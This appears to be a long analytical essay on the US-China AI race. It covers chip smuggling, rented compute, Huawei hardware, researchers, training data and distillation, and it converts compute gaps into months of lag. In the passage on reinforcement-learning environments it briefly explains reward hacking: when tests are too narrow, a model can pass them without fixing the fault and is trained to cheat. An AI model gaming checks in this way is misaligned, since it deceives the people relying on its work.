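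Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards for AI in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards fall just under US export limits. The charity doesn't convert them into H100-equivalents, and cards built for single computers are harder to join into large training clusters.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the number in two ways. It first added up the missing chips described in court cases and press investigations, reduced the total for allegations that might be false, and then increased it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public. That gave 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the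 chips each one sold, which gave 700,000.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch's list of missing chips. In the first, American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server maker, sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though it also alleges that most of the servers ended up there. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia later found only about 86,000 at its sites. Reporters inferred that the rest had gone to China, but no court has established this.

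Trade statistics provide evidence independent of these cases. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. The drop suggests that much of the trade was illicit, although smugglers may have changed routes rather than stopped.

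Smuggled chips are also harder to use. Nvidia won't repair them, and ChinaTalk questions how many end up in clusters large enough for serious training. Some evidently do, since Anthropic cites US officials and press reports saying that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies get the largest share of their American compute by renting it. American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a company that can't buy an Nvidia chip for a data centre in Beijing may legally rent the same chip in Malaysia. Tencent rents from Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of top Nvidia chips in Norway, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. The biggest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is the size of a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next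 to Singapore.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much American compute Chinese firms rent. All four major American providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese firms. A blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. At the upper end, China would have more than 40% of the world's AI compute, which is hard to reconcile with Chinese labs' complaints of a shortage.

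Chinese labs can probably do large-scale training on rented chips abroad, though ChinaTalk suspects that the distance rules it out. The chips in a cluster must exchange data very quickly, but they don't need a quick connection to the lab's offices. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to carry the finished model home. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. MiniMax rents all its research compute and Z.ai rents most of its own, though their accounts don't show where the chips are.

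### Chips made in China

China's domestic supply of AI chips also depends on foreign parts. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, designs the Ascend series. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, was found to have made about three million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei through a Chinese front company. RAND estimated that their combined computing power equaled that of about a million Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 of Huawei's 910B chips and 650,000 of the 910C. If a 910B uses one die and a 910C two, those chips need 1.9 million dies, so TSMC alone could have supplied all of them.

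Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast the same share for 2026, down from 5% in 2025 and falling to 2% in 2027, TrendForce reported. The share falls in 2027 even though the forecast assumes that Huawei doubles its output, because Nvidia's grows faster. Google and Amazon also make their own AI chips, so the gap with the whole American industry is wider. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank that takes a hard line on China, cites an estimate of 1% to 2% of US output.

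Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The US banned its sale to China in December 2024, and Chinese makers are only beginning to produce it. Epoch estimates that only 16% of Huawei's 2026 chips contain Chinese HBM. Half use slower memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

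Huawei designed its latest chip, the Ascend 950, around this shortage. A model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which requires fast memory because the model rereads its weights and KV cache at each step. One version of the 950 uses the slower memory and handles the reading, while the other uses the scarce HBM and handles the writing.

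DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training on Chinese chips is rarer. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* found only two notable Chinese models trained on Chinese chips by 2025. Epoch AI blames buggy, poorly documented software and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. This may be changing. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible.

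Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is among the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images of the site's cooling equipment that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, a Google site of the same size as Horinger was the largest in August 2024, so Horinger is about two years behind the largest sites.

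Under Denain and Wu's formula, a training run the size of Qwen3-Max's would occupy all of Horinger for about nine days, if the site's chips matched the H100 in practice and reached 25% utilisation at 16-bit precision. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 290 days there and about 20 on Colossus 2. By this estimate, Chinese hardware is sufficient for the models that Chinese labs released in 2025, but not for runs as large as the biggest American ones. Real runs at Horinger would probably take longer, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's.

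Counting only sales inside China makes Chinese chips look stronger. Chinese companies shipped 41% of the AI chips sold there in 2025 and Nvidia 55%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China. Neither count includes smuggled or rented chips, which together make up more than half of ChinaTalk's total.

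### Why electricity does not make up for chips

China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, TIME notes, and American data centres face delays because of an ageing grid. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, but the US and its allies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. Some investors expect energy to decide the contest. A strategist at the bank Jefferies told Fortune (2026) that China was the big winner in the technology war, partly because of its advantage in power generation.

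Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. Horinger's computers draw 170 megawatts, or about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $150 million. Epoch puts the cost of building and equipping the site at $6.4 billion, so free electricity would save about 2% of that each year.

Cheap power makes weak chips more practical. RAND estimated that China would need 300,000 Ascend 910Cs to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, and a country with spare electricity can power the extra chips. But China first has to make the 300,000 chips. Power would matter much more if China could get as many chips as it wanted, or if American companies had more chips than they could power.

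### Where the shortage shows

Users notice the chip shortage first. A few days after Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, the company admitted on social media that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". Mint reported that usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common, and that DeepSeek had delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. A year later, demand for K3 strained Moonshot's capacity again. Mint argued that inference was holding the industry back more than training, because a lab can recover the cost of a training run over a model's lifetime but never recovers what it loses on each answer.

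The accounts of the listed Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, point to a less visible gap in research spending. Excluding final training runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent about $190 million in the year to June 2025 and MiniMax about $110 million in the year to September. OpenAI therefore spent 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax on experiments, compared with about 18 and 15 times as much on final runs. The Chinese labs could pay for a finished model more easily than for the failed experiments that teach a lab how to build its next one.

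Some of this shortage comes from a lack of money. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that both limited capital and export controls constrain Chinese start-ups. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025 and paid around 60% more for the same compute because of sanctions. On these estimates, American companies would have gained about 6.4 times as much new compute. The ratio would still be 4 to 1 if prices were equal, though Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the chips they wanted. DeepSeek and Moonshot have since raised billions of dollars, so money probably limits them less than it did.

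## The part played by researchers and training data

Chips are of little use to a lab without researchers to train models and data to train them on. Many commentators credit China with an advantage in both, because its universities produce so many engineers and its 1.4 billion people generate so much data. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, thinks both advantages are overrated. Qian also argues that Americans use them as an excuse not to slow AI development, a view that gives Qian a reason to play them down. The evidence is much better for an advantage in researchers than for one in data.

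### Where top researchers study and work

Most counts of top AI researchers are based on papers at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, which accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2025. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang for the Carnegie Endowment, traces the careers of about 10,000 of that year's 25,677 authors from first degree to current employer, and treats the country of the first degree as the country of origin. The career details came from OpenReview, where researchers submit their papers and enter their own histories, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

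The think tank MacroPolo made similar counts for 2019 and 2022. The 2019 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the later sample sizes come from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the sample | 675 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
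| First degree in the US | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the US | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-trained researchers who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Of the researchers who work in China, 97% also took their first degree there. Among those who work in the United States, 34% took their first degree there and about as many took theirs in China. The Economist counted the authors on 600 randomly chosen papers from the same conference and found a slightly smaller Chinese lead, with 37% working in China and 32% in the United States.

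The "top" category now covers many more people than it did in 2022, when NeurIPS had 9,617 authors, little more than a third of the 2025 number. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) used a stricter definition and found that in 2022 far more of the top 2% of researchers worked in the United States than in any other country. The 2025 count is therefore better evidence of how many capable researchers China has than of where the very best ones work.

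The Economist also warns that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers now work for labs that publish little, so a count of authors misses many of the people who build GPT and Claude. Consistent with this, Google employed more NeurIPS authors than any other institution in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University were the top two. The same bias probably affects ICLR, another leading conference. Mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contributions from ICLR's top 50 institutions in 2026, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), and the top four were all Chinese universities.

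### DeepSeek's staff

The best evidence about the people inside a Chinese lab concerns DeepSeek. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, looked up the careers of everyone who signed its main papers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) covered 223 authors of five papers. Their June 2026 update added two papers and covered 356 authors. The pair could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

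The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors held a degree from outside China. But Johnston and Zegart found that only ten of the 31 people who signed all seven papers had clearly stayed in China throughout. Both findings can be right, since a visiting post abroad counts as an affiliation but doesn't lead to a degree, and the two groups may not be the same people. Many of the stays were short. In the first study, 24% of the authors had some tie to the United States, and 63% of those had spent just one year there.

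Some of that experience probably mattered. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. But citations are a doubtful measure of what people knew when DeepSeek hired them. The median for all the authors rose from 249 to 681 in a single year, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's own papers.

Johnston and Zegart want Washington to compete harder for researchers, and they point out that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But their sample included only people who had worked on DeepSeek's papers, so most were likely to be in China regardless of what other Chinese researchers did. A study of whether the United States is losing the researchers it trains would need to start with people who were in America.

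### Who stayed and who went back

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The 87 stayed through years of visa delays, pandemic travel bans and prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed.

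Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was among the ten who left. He had been lead author of widely cited papers during a doctorate in America. Another prominent returnee is Yao Shunyu, now chief AI scientist at Tencent. Qian objects that a few famous names don't amount to a brain drain, and the figure of 87 supports this. But famous returnees can still have a large effect. Kimi K3 would probably not exist without Yang. Two of the ten founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

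The 100 researchers had all reached America by 2019, so their choices are weak evidence about younger people who never went, and those younger people account for much of the change. More Chinese graduates now stay for further study and then take jobs at home, which Ma and Yang attribute to a booming Chinese industry and tighter American visa rules. More are also returning from abroad. The Economist found that 28% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees were back in China in 2025, up from 12% in 2019.

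Almost all researchers who move between the two countries still go from China to the United States. For every researcher with an American first degree working in China, 30 with Chinese degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. Counting movement to and from all countries, the United States employed 2,145 more of the sampled researchers than it had trained, while China employed 1,729 fewer than it had trained.

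### Pay and headcount

American labs pay more, but estimates of the difference vary widely. Qian puts salaries at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of those at American ones. Epoch AI compared junior researchers and found a much smaller difference. OpenAI and Anthropic pay them about $350,000 a year. DeepSeek pays 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, 14 times a year, or $100,000 to $200,000 annually. After adjusting for lower prices in China, Epoch AI puts American salaries at about twice DeepSeek's.

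The two estimates may describe different people. Qian doesn't say which jobs the comparison covers, and the difference could be larger for senior staff, who often receive much of their pay in shares. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that the best-paid specialists in China earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, so some Chinese researchers earn far more than a junior at OpenAI. Qian notes that American labs also offer researchers more chips for trying out their own ideas and a first look at the newest results.

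Chinese labs are also smaller. By Qian's count, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. A year earlier it had closer to a sixth. Anthropic then employed about 940 people, and Asia News Network's *China faces talent shortage amid DeepSeek-fuelled AI jobs surge* put DeepSeek's staff at 150. The ratio fell mostly because Anthropic grew.

Total headcount exaggerates the difference in research staff between American and Chinese labs, because American labs also employ people in sales and customer support. DeepSeek puts little effort into sales. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that only one of the company's 47 job advertisements in June 2026 was for a sales role. The groups that build a single model may be closer in size. The Economist looked at 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of them in marketing and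 design, while 356 people are credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers.

Company accounts also suggest that Chinese labs are less short of people than of chips. In Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent about $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except compute, including staff. At annual rates, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $420 million on the same items. That is a seventh of Anthropic's spending, compared with an eleventh for compute. Because salaries are lower in China, a dollar also pays for more researchers there.

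### Whether small, young teams work faster

Some admirers of the Chinese labs see their small size as a strength. In a group of *n* people there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs who might have to coordinate with each other. For 150 people that is about 11,000 pairs, and for 5,300 people, Anthropic's headcount in September 2026, it is about 14 million. A large organisation deals with this by adding managers and approval steps, which take time. In a small lab with little hierarchy, a researcher with an idea can go straight to whoever controls the chips. The people who design a model can also sit with those who write the software that runs it, which helps with savings such as DeepSeek's 8-bit training, where the two jobs overlap. Young researchers, the argument continues, are less attached to established methods and more willing to work long hours.

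Chinese AI labs hire young people. Wu and colleagues at Epoch AI compared advertisements for technical jobs and found that American labs asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese labs for 1.6, or 3.4 if one counts only advertisements that give a number. Campus recruitment accounts for nearly a fifth of the open engineering jobs at the Chinese labs, and ByteDance has a programme for students and recent graduates called Top Seed. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek "hires on ability, not experience". Part of the gap, however, reflects government pressure on Chinese universities to place graduates through campus recruitment, not only the labs' own choices.

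DeepSeek also has a stable core of 31 people, who signed all seven papers while the total number of authors grew by 60%. The Hoover study found that ability was evenly spread among them, whereas a few researchers with very high citation counts stood out at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector*. In the first study, the core's members averaged more than 1,500 citations, which Johnston and Zegart took as refuting the story that inexperienced people had built R1.

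This evidence shows who works at the labs but not how fast they work. Testing the claim would require comparing how long small and large teams take to finish similar projects with similar numbers of chips. The closest comparison favours the larger lab, but it is weak. Epoch AI heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. DeepSeek's R1 came about four months after o1, but a finished public model takes longer than an internal reproduction.

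Small teams are also vulnerable to poaching. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left large Chinese internet firms in a year. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed unit, and about 30 joined Tencent, including Feng Jiashi, who now leads its work on models that handle images as well as text. These moves benefit Chinese labs as a group, because people take what they have learned to their next employer. Beijing is more worried about losing staff to foreign employers. Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* reports that it restricts overseas travel by AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. These restrictions could make those jobs less attractive.

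### Why a large population gives little training data

People who believe China has a data advantage point to the size of its population, the reach of state surveillance and the idea that China has no data privacy, which Interconnected calls a misconception. The population could produce enough text for pre-training. If a billion people each typed 500 tokens a day, in 72 days they would produce as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, 36 trillion tokens. But most of it would be short private messages that repeat one another, and a model learns little about physics or programming from them.

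Labs can't easily get this text anyway. Much of Chinese online life happens inside apps such as the messaging service WeChat and the social network Rednote, which Qian calls "walled gardens" because they block the crawlers that copy web pages. Chinese companies have little reason to exchange data with one another. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of content on the open web. Chinese and American labs therefore pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western text. Interconnected's author met a researcher at a Chinese lab who said they loved Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that labs everywhere use.

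Pre-training also takes a shrinking share of a lab's compute. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that it took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7% by late 2026, while post-training would rise from about 5% to 55%. The later figures are projections, but even if they are far off, raw text matters much less than it did when people began to talk about a Chinese data advantage.

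Interconnected makes an exception for manufacturing and supply chains, where China has a great deal of data because of its many factories. This data could help with industrial software or robots, but it does little for the general reasoning and coding that the frontier benchmarks measure.

### Expert examples and RL environments

Post-training needs material that few people produce in ordinary life. For supervised fine-tuning, a doctor or engineer has to solve a problem and write out each step. For reinforcement learning, someone has to build an environment, which consists of a task, a simulated workspace where the model can act, and a checker that scores the result.

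A coding environment might start from a real program with a known fault. The model gets a copy of the program, a description of the fault, and tools for reading and editing files. When the model finishes, the checker runs hidden tests and rewards the model if they all pass. Good tests are hard to write. If they are too narrow, the model can pass them without repairing the fault, and RL will then train it to cheat. A lab needs thousands of such environments, varied enough for the skill to carry over to new work.

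Chinese labs buy some training data and environments, as American labs do from companies such as Surge and Mercor, but Qian says the Chinese industry that supplies them is at a very early stage. One team told Interconnected that it had tried Chinese vendors and given up because the quality was poor and the vendors couldn't guarantee it. The shortage of good vendors is a main reason some labs use the outputs of American models instead. Moonshot showed with K3 that a Chinese lab can run environments on a huge scale, but labs still need a source of tasks to put in them.

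Interconnected expects the shortage to end, because supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and Chinese companies will start doing it if labs are willing to pay. China's large supply of well-educated people, including doctors and programmers, would then be an advantage, and their worked answers would cost less if they earn less than their American counterparts. Companies would first have to learn to recruit these experts and check their work.

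### Labs with data of their own

Chinese labs inside large firms can also use data from the rest of the company. ByteDance has enormous amounts of video, and Xiaomi has records of how people use its phones and other devices. Interconnected rates this data at least as highly as Google's and Apple's, and compares it with the YouTube videos Google can use for Gemini. Independent labs have less data, though MiniMax is a partial exception because around 70% of its revenue comes from consumer products such as Talkie, a companion app, and the video service Hailuo. Conversations with a companion app are useful for training a chatbot to be good company, but they contain few worked solutions to engineering problems. Labs that publish their weights also lose some usage data, since they can't see what people do with copies that run on other companies' machines.

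Interconnected argued in about June 2026 that labs inside large firms need distillation less. At that time, Anthropic had publicly accused only independent labs of it. Anthropic's September report is evidence against that view. Alibaba, which has vast shopping and cloud businesses, had made more exchanges with Claude than all the other accused companies together. It mainly wanted help with reasoning and software engineering, and a shopping site's records contain little of either.

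By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind, the Hindustan Times reported. So even though ByteDance has one of the world's largest collections of video and user behaviour, this has not made up for the lack of other models' outputs. ByteDance can offer weaker models for a while because its other businesses bring in money. For an AI lab inside a large firm, that income may be a more important advantage than the firm's data.

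### Competing at all and competing quickly

China's researchers are a large part of the reason it can compete. A lab that follows others still has to work out what they did, often from very little information. Epoch AI gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins that is similar to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. A small academic team built it within seven months of AlphaFold 2's debut, before DeepMind had published its methods in full. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half as much training compute. China is one of the few countries with enough people who have this kind of skill to staff several labs at once.

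The number of researchers explains less about the speed. China's share of NeurIPS authors rose from 27% to 41% between 2022 and 2025, but the capability gap narrowed after early 2024 and had widened again by the end of 2025. American spending on chips grew enormously in the same years, which may have offset some of the benefit. Chinese labs also seem to lack enough chips for the good researchers they already have. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews counts only about a dozen Chinese companies that can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training. At the other labs, another hundred good researchers would mostly be left waiting for chips.

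Labs pre-train on web text that is open to everyone, so Chinese labs started with neither a handicap nor an advantage there. In post-training, they have had to work without the data suppliers that American labs rely on, which has probably slowed them. Any explanation of why they have stayed so close to the frontier has to include how they overcame the lack of suppliers as well as the shortage of chips.

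## How much of the gap each explanation accounts for

Analysts mostly use months of lag as a common unit for comparing the effects of chips, distilled data, engineering and researchers. To convert a shortage of compute into months, they need to estimate catch-up efficiency, which is how fast the training compute needed to reach an already achieved capability level falls each year. If that requirement falls fourfold a year and a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year, an equally capable model will take 2.5 × 10²⁵ next year.

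### Three estimates of catch-up efficiency

In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several colleagues published the best-known low estimate, about threefold a year. It covers only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and other colleagues, puts the annual gain at about sixfold.

The highest estimate comes from models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of 12 scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it uses the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of a line fitted to their compute by release date gives the annual gain in compute efficiency at that score. The median gain is about 16-fold a year, and an average with subjective weights for each score is 57-fold.

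The gains at individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold figure is an extrapolation from only seven months of 2025, starting with xAI's Grok 3. Critics think Grok 3 used far more compute than it needed, which would make the models that followed look remarkably efficient. Dropping Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which critics also consider wasteful, lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at about 16-fold. American labs rarely disclose training compute, so most of their closed models are missing from the data. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, which would make the gain at that score smaller.

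The estimate is also inflated because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and because reasoning models get some of their performance from compute used at inference, which training compute doesn't include. With allowances for these problems and for earlier research, a central estimate might be 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. Threefold is still probably too low for a lab that is catching up, because such a lab also benefits from post-training methods and other models' outputs.

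### From a compute gap to a lag

Suppose a lab has 1/*R* of its rival's compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the lab needs *g*ᵗ times less compute than its rival did. It catches up with the rival's original model when *g*ᵗ = *R*, so

lag in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026). With a sixfold annual gain, the lag would be ln 16 / ln 6 = 2.77 / 1.79 = 1.55 years, or about 19 months.

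Chinese labs lag by about 6.5 months, according to 80,000 Hours, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. In that time, the required compute falls by a factor of *g* to the power 0.54. Dividing 16 by that factor gives the extra efficiency that Chinese labs must be getting from other sources.

| Annual gain | Lag from a 16-fold compute gap | Fall in required compute over 6.5 months | Extra efficiency needed |
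|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 1.8-fold | 9-fold |
| 6-fold | 19 months | 2.6-fold | 6-fold |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 9-fold | 1.7-fold |

This formula holds the lab's compute fixed while it catches up, but both sides keep buying chips. If compute on both sides grows by a factor *c* each year and the ratio between them stays the same, the lag shortens to

lag in years = ln(*R*) / ln(*g* × *c*)

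If compute on both sides grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's compute spending does, the three lags would be 13, 10 and 6 months. Chinese labs would then need to be about four times as efficient as American labs at the lowest rate and three times as efficient at the middle rate, and would need no advantage at the highest.

### What distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold gap in compute should put Chinese labs about 13 months behind, based on how capabilities have scaled with compute. The second formula gives almost the same answer if efficiency triples and compute quadruples each year. The institute then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The lag is proportional to the logarithm of the compute ratio, so halving the lag is equivalent to reducing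 the ratio from 16 to its square root, 4.

ChinaTalk reports that the institute calibrated its estimate partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1, and says such evidence is scarce. A Chinese lab could probably get less from Claude than those experiments suggest, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning and could generate as much as it wanted. But a lab that wants coding skills can learn a lot from the code and actions a model produces, even without seeing its reasoning.

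The calculation also leaves none of the gap for the other explanations to account for. Thirteen months minus 6.5 is exactly the observed lag, so every other difference between the two sides would have to cancel out. ChinaTalk thinks a follower gains more than distillation alone provides, and calls the wider benefit "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. American labs pay a premium for new datasets and RL environments, and sellers often offer the same material much more cheaply months later. A lab that waits could buy it for, say, a tenth of the price and spend the savings elsewhere. ChinaTalk's article argues that Washington could slow American labs without losing the lead, a claim that is more plausible if Chinese labs depend heavily on drafting.

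If drafting shortens the Chinese lag by more than 6.5 months, then either compute alone would put Chinese labs more than 13 months behind, or American labs have offsetting advantages, such as better-paid researchers. ChinaTalk also adds about two months to the measured American lead, because US labs use their best models internally before release. The lead would then be closer to nine months, and drafting would account for fewer months.

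Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gave a similar estimate, telling the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The newspaper put the current gap at three to six months, so losing distillation could add slightly less than that. At the 13-fold annual rate implied by the Institute for Progress's numbers, the added delay is equivalent to at most 1.9 to 3.6 times as much compute.

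In an April essay for Epoch AI, Ho asked whether a lab with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods or using their models. Ho didn't estimate the effect of each in months. Ho judged that inventing methods favours neither side much, though it may favour labs with more chips. Copying helps followers only a little more, because leaders can copy too. A lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept improving.

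Ho thought distillation was the strongest of the three explanations and probably worth several-fold, but not the full tenfold. The evidence is thin. In DeepSeek's experiments, learning from R1 reduced the pre-training compute a Qwen model needed several-fold on GPQA but by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH, so the estimate depends on the benchmark. Across a broader set of tests, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treated sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learn from, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Mini models do recall facts noticeably worse.

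Some researchers think all these estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that Chinese labs wouldn't slow down much without access to American models. It accepts that distilled text gives a model a good start in reasoning, especially when a lab adds it before post-training begins. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told Congress that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Neither source estimates the size of the effect. If distillation were worth only 1.5 times as much compute, the Institute for Progress's calculation would need another factor of 2.7. For the sceptics to be right, either Chinese labs must have another large advantage or catch-up efficiency must be much higher than threefold a year.

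### The other explanations on the same scale

American chips roughly triple China's compute, by ChinaTalk's count. The table shows this factor and the others in months, converted at the 13-fold annual rate.

| Source of the advantage | Equivalent in compute | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, Institute for Progress | 4-fold | 6.5 months |
| Distillation, Khan | Up to 1.9- to 3.6-fold | Up to 3–6 months |
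| Distillation, Epoch AI | Several-fold, probably under 10-fold | Under 11 months |
| American chips, from ChinaTalk's count | 3.1-fold | 5 months |
| Better engineering than American labs | No measured advantage | Unknown |
| Researchers and data | No estimate | Unknown |

The 16-fold compute gap already includes the American chips that Chinese labs have, so losing them would add five months to the 13. Without those chips, the compute gap would be about 50-fold. The effect on training could be larger, because Chinese labs rarely train large models on Chinese chips. But it could be smaller if labs moved their customers' requests to Chinese chips and kept their existing American ones for training.

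The effect of engineering is harder to measure because it depends on the difference between Chinese and American gains. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain in the year from K2 to K3 was below even the threefold trend in pre-training, but American labs don't publish comparable figures. All the other gains require good researchers, and nobody has estimated how much longer the lag would be with fewer of them.

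### Where the calculations fail

The high estimates of catch-up efficiency already include some gains from distillation, because many of the models that reach a given score with record-low compute are Chinese, and some of those learned from stronger models. Adding a separate gain from distillation to the 60-fold rate would therefore count part of that gain twice. The rate also can't show that Chinese labs would follow closely without distillation, because it partly reflects progress they made by using it. The threefold rate mostly avoids these problems, but it describes an older way of building models.

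The result also depends on whose compute the analyst compares. The table gives the lag in months for the compute ratios between countries, top labs and single training runs, assuming that compute on both sides grows fourfold a year.

| Compute ratio | 3-fold annual gain | 6-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (countries) | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 (o1 and R1) | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 (labs) | 13 | 10 | 6 |
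| 33 (Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max) | 17 | 13 | 8 |

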